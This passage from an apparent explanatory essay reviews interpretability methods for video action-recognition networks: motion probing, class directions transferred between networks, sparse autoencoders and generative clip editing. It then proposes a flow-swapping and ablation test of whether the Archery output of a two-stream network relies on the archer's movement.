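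The average for camera movement was above 90%, and the best layers were 60–70% of the way through the networks. The same procedure gave results near chance for recognising physically impossible events, such as objects passing through each other. So modern video features contain a lot of information about how the camera moves. An Archery output built on them could easily use a habitual pan from archer to target, although the experiment doesn't show that any class output does this. A test that only freezes clips would count such an output as relying on motion, without showing that the motion was the camera's.

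### Pushing along a class direction

Instead of removing something from the clip, one can change the hidden features and watch the class outputs. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compute a direction in a hidden layer for every class. For a video network it is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{\partial h_L(X)}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Big], \qquad v_c = J_\ell^\top w_c$$

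Here $X$ is a real clip, $P$ is the set of positions, each a place in the picture and a time, and $h_{\ell,p}$ is the list of features in layer $\ell$ at position $p$. The list $h_L(X)$ contains the features just before the last layer, which multiplies them by the weights $w_c$ to get the output for class $c$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how small changes in layer $\ell$ affect $h_L$, averaged over positions and clips. The vector $v_c$ is the direction in which a small change to layer $\ell$ raises the output for class $c$ fastest on average.

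Activation maximisation follows the same sort of gradient, but its optimised patterns may be far from anything the network normally processes. The direction $v_c$ avoids this problem because it comes from the network's behaviour close to real clips. However, $v_c$ is a list of numbers, so it can't be inspected visually.

Murphy and Brostow mostly tested whether the directions from one network also work in another. They used eight networks from six families, all trained on Kinetics-400. For each ordered pair of networks from different families, they found the rotation that best aligns their directions for 318 actions. They then rotated the first network's direction for one of 80 other actions and added it at every position of a late layer in the second network. They repeated the experiment on Something-Something v2, a dataset covering 174 ways of handling objects, such as pushing something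 from left to right.

The intended action became the second network's top prediction on 48–68% of clips on average, depending on the dataset and the types of network. When the rotation came from wrongly matched actions, this happened on at most 0.2% of clips. Results varied a lot between individual pairs. With VideoMAE as the second network, the intended action became the top prediction on only 12–37% of clips.

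These numbers are much better than those from colour-video activation maximisation in the transfer test, but the tasks are very different. Here, the rotation had already adapted each direction to the second network, and the change was made close to the output. The result suggests that different networks arrange their action classes in similar ways. It doesn't show what the networks base those classes on, since two networks that both recognise guitars by shape would also arrange their classes similarly.

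To test whether the class directions depend on movement, Murphy and Brostow shuffled the frames of clips. This barely affected accuracy on Kinetics-400 and left the arrangement of the directions nearly unchanged, with a similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same arrangement. The direction that pushes a Kinetics classifier towards "playing guitar" would therefore be much the same if the frames of the guitar clips were in random order.

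Shuffling or freezing the frames made accuracy collapse in all three networks tested on Something-Something v2: V-JEPA 2 (2025), VideoMAE-B and TimeSformer-B. The last two have designs that also appeared in the Kinetics experiment. These designs can therefore use the order of frames, but largely ignore it when the classes don't require it. The training data seem to matter more than the age or type of the network.

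UCF101 classes resemble Kinetics classes in that many involve equipment and typical settings, so I expect many UCF101 class outputs in colour-video networks to still work when the frames are shuffled too. But shuffled frames still contain every pose, and shuffling adds a lot of false movement. A class output could therefore depend on movement even if it doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

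### Switching off features

A class direction mixes everything that raises the output. Sparse autoencoders are meant to split such mixtures into parts that people can name. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) applied them to two networks, DINOv2 and VideoMAE. For each patch of each frame, the network produces a list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder learns to rebuild this list from a dictionary of 6,144 features, using only 64 at once. One feature responded to flat surfaces across many actions. Another responded to objects being pushed off a table, most strongly at the pushing hand.

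To find out which features matter for recognising actions, they trained a linear classifier on the dictionary features of DINOv2, using clips from Something-Something v2. They then set its most heavily weighted features to zero without retraining it. In the version of the autoencoder where removing just ten features had the largest effect, the results were:

| Features set to zero | Most heavily weighted | Chosen at random |
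|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 14.1% | 17.4% |

Ten of the 6,144 features account for nearly half of the accuracy. But these features can't detect movement, because DINOv2 is an image network that processes each frame separately. The linear classifier may be relying on hands, surfaces and types of object. The experiment also provides no evidence about the class outputs of a trained action recognition network, because the classifier was added later to fixed features.

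Strangely, removing 100 features does less damage than removing 10. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this kind of recovery to interactions between features with positive and negative weights. Suppose a class score contains $5a - 5b$, and the features $a$ and $b$ usually occur together at a strength of 1, so that they cancel. Removing $a$ changes the score by −5, but removing both changes nothing. A large effect from removing one feature can therefore mean that an opposing feature is no longer cancelled. The same could happen when someone removes a single movement from a clip.

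Ordinary sparse autoencoders also choose their 64 active features separately for each frame, so a feature for a hand may switch on, off and on again while the hand moves steadily. The correlation between a feature's values in successive frames was 0.277 for these autoencoders, compared with 0.435 for the original DINOv2 features. Dokme and Vishwanath trained other versions with a reward for keeping the same features active at the same place in successive frames. One of these reached 0.462, but it rebuilt the original features less accurately.

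With such a dictionary for the fusion network's motion pathway, one could test whether the features in an optimised pattern matter for real clips. One would list the features that the Archery pattern activates most, check which of them are also active in real archery clips, and set those to zero. If the Archery output for the real clips hardly fell, the network would not be relying on what the pattern shows when it classifies them.

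### Editing what happens in a clip

The video generator of Wang and colleagues, which showed that a classifier labelled stepping backwards as kicking, makes visible changes to real clips. The edited clip must start from the same first frame, so the person and the room stay the same and only what happens next changes. The generator turned a clip of hand waving into versions that the classifier labelled as taking a selfie, pointing at something and staggering. With the classifier of facial expressions, its edits produced the intended decision 99% of the time.

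These edits show that changing a person's behaviour is enough to change the classifier's decision. Except for the synthetic moving shapes, they don't isolate movement, because a person who raises both arms also ends up in a different pose, and a single late frame showing that pose might be enough to change the decision. The edits also don't show which features are necessary for a classification. A generated retreat can raise the "kicking" output even if the output for most real kicks depends on the raised leg.

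An edit can include movements that don't matter, as one of the researchers' comparisons illustrates. They turned a salute into cheering with and without the stage that first reproduces the original clip. With that stage, the person raised both arms on the spot; without it, the person stepped to the right first. The classifier's confidence was 0.98 in both cases. Somebody who saw only the second video might conclude that stepping sideways is part of what the network classifies as cheering.

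### A test for Archery

Feichtenhofer and colleagues report no test in which they remove the movement of a class pattern from real clips. The later interventions have the components such a test would need, but none of them starts from an optimised pattern.

For the fusion network, a crude version of the test requires no editing at all. The two pathways have separate inputs, so one can combine the colour frames of an archery clip with the flow of a golf clip, and vice versa. With invented values, the Archery output might be:

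| | Flow from archery | Flow from golf |
|---|---|---|
| Colour frames from archery | 20 | 17 |
| Colour frames from golf | 6 | 2 |

Changing the flow lowers the output by 3 or 4, while changing the colour frames lowers it by 14 or 15. So this network would rely mostly on appearance, even if its optimised flow looked like archery. If the top right value were 8 and the bottom left value were 14, it would rely mostly on movement.

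The frames and the flow are both real, so neither pathway receives unusual input. But the archer in the frames and the golfer in the flow will be in different places, and the fusion layer combines the pathways position by position. Swapping the flow between two archery clips from different long videos would measure the effect of this mismatch. If that swap alone lowered the output from 20 to 17, the golf movement would not have lowered it any further.

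Swapping the entire flow tests whether the output relies on movement, but not whether it relies on the movement in the pattern. The finer test would go like this:

1. Several people watch the Archery pattern, made from different random starts and at each γ, and mark the matching movement in real archery clips. They might mark the drawing arm and the hand leaving the string. They do this before anyone computes a score.
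2. In each clip, the researchers replace the marked flow with the flow of the background around it. Simply using zero would leave a motionless hole whenever the camera pans.
3. In a second copy, they remove the same amount of movement over an equally large area somewhere else, such as the archer's head and legs.
4. In a third copy, they leave the movement in place but repeat one flow field within the marked area, to see whether its development over time matters.
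5. They add the marked movement to clips of people doing something else, at the corresponding place on the body.

If the network relies on the motion, step 2 should lower the Archery output clearly more than step 3 does. Step 5 should also raise the Archery output more than the other 100 outputs; this comparison is needed because an added movement might raise all of them. If step 4 has little effect, the network recognises the arm by its outline or direction rather than by the course of the draw. The same procedure would test whether the network relies on moving eyes for ApplyLipstick, as suspected.

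The researchers should record the class outputs, since accuracy can stay the same even when an output changes a lot. If the Archery output falls from 20 to 12 and no other output exceeds 5, the network still classifies the clip as archery. In the experiments on frozen and shuffled clips, where accuracy was the main measure, a class's output may likewise have fallen considerably even if its accuracy fell by less than one point.

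A test split has only about 37 archery clips, from roughly seven long videos, and clips from the same video will tend to give similar results. Seven independent cases are enough to detect a large effect but not a subtle one. Repeating the test on all three splits, each with its own trained network, would roughly triple the number of independent cases and show whether networks with the same design but different training clips rely on the same movement.

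For colour-video networks, someone would have to edit the frames themselves, probably with a generator like the one Wang and colleagues used. The sham edit, in which the generator first reproduces an archery clip with its movement intact, is especially important there because any fall in the Archery output at that stage comes from the generator. Only a further fall, when the archer holds the bow without drawing it, would be evidence that the output relies on the draw.
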